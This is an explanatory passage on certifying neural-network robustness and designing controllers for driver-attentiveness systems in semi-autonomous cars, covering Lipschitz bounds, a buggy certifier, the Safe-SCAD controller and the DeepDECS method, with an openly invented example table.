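In the toy driver-reaction network from the section on targeted checks, the scores are 3 for "fast", 2 + x1 for "medium" and x1 + x2 for "slow". The gap between "fast" and "medium" is 1 − x1, and its rate of change is bounded by 1. The gap between "fast" and "slow" is 3 − x1 − x2, with a bound of √2. At the origin the gaps are 1 and 3, so the program can certify any distance below 1, the distance at which "medium" first ties with "fast".

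The result is exact because the toy network has no hidden layers. For a deeper network, the program multiplies the bounds of the layers, and the product is often too large. For example, the miniature network from the first section passes v and −v through two ReLUs and adds the results. Each of its two layers can stretch a distance by up to √2, so the product is 2, although the output never changes faster than the input. The bound is twice as large as necessary, which halves the certified distance. This approach therefore works best with networks trained to keep the bounds small, such as those trained with the method of Leino and colleagues, which inspired this approach.

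Errors in the certifier's code can also make the check wrong. Tobler and colleagues found that the earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues could compute bounds that were far too small. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. These changes cancel out, so the network was no more robust than before. Yet the certifier reported that 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust within an L2 distance of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

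They found two other faults. The certifier accepted any output whose scores were all equal, at any distance, and rounding could reduce a bound to zero. Their own program uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and they proved its code correct with Dafny, a tool for verifying software. They acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain.

The global proofs in the previous section could serve the same purpose, because the running system would only have to compare the network's confidence on the live input with the proved threshold.

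### What the Safe-SCAD controller does with the answer

*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes the controller that was meant to use the takeover predictions. The network, DeepTake, uses data from the car, eye-tracking glasses and smartwatch sensors to predict whether the driver would respond to a request to take over, how quickly and how well. The system combines these predictions with the car's speed to rate the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller then chooses which alerts to turn on and whether to slow the car.

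In the planned design, the system lowers the attention rating when the sensor data lie outside the regions that verification found to be robust. For example, it might treat a driver as semi-attentive even though the network's predictions suggest full attention, and the controller would then respond accordingly, perhaps with a warning sound. In 2021, the designers said this part was still under development.

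This is a cautious way to deal with an incomplete list, but how much it inconveniences drivers depends on the list's coverage. If only a tenth of live inputs fall inside certified regions, the system would lower the rating nine times out of ten, and attentive drivers would get frequent alerts. The designers want to minimise this nuisance, along with risk and lost journey time.

Lowering the rating can also create a risk. If a driver rated inattentive does not become more alert within a set time (a UK consultation proposed 15 seconds), the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre. This can mean stopping in a motorway lane, which the designers regard as a last resort. The system should therefore be slower to move a driver from "semi-attentive" to "inattentive" just because the input is missing from the list.

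The design does not correct errors inside certified regions. DeepTake is 83 to 96 per cent accurate, depending on the prediction, and the designers consider this sufficient because the cars they have in mind can stop safely without the driver. But if the network wrongly rates a distracted driver as attentive, the car still misses the chance to alert that driver earlier.

### Separate error rates for verified and unverified inputs

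*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a later method for designing controllers for systems in which a neural network classifies the surroundings. DeepDECS measures how often the network is wrong instead of assuming that verified answers are right. It splits labelled test data by whether verification succeeds for each input. For each part, it builds a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each answer for each true label.

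The following invented figures for 1,000 test inputs show why the split helps:

| Verification result | True state | Network says "attentive" | Network says "inattentive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Attentive | 392 | 8 |
| Verified | Inattentive | 10 | 190 |
| Not verified | Attentive | 168 | 32 |
| Not verified | Inattentive | 50 | 150 |

The network is right 90 per cent of the time overall, and about 10 per cent of its "attentive" answers are wrong. When these answers are split by whether the input is verified, the error rate is 2.5 per cent for verified inputs and 23 per cent for unverified ones. A controller can then leave the driver alone in the first case and give a mild alert in the second. If the two error rates were similar, the verification result would be of little use to the controller, and this would be visible in the test data before deployment.

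DeepDECS puts these error rates into a model of how the system moves between states. It then uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of events such as a collision, to find a controller that meets the system's requirements. The guarantee covers the system's average behaviour over many inputs, so it can allow for a verified answer that is wrong. But it depends on test data that resemble real use. The running system must also perform the same verification check that the engineers used on the test data, and finish it in time.

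Retraining the network changes its error rates, so the old controller may no longer meet its requirements. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to this case by measuring the updated network's uncertainty and building a new controller while the system runs. After retraining, a system that uses a stored list of regions should treat every live input as unverified until the verifier has rechecked the regions.
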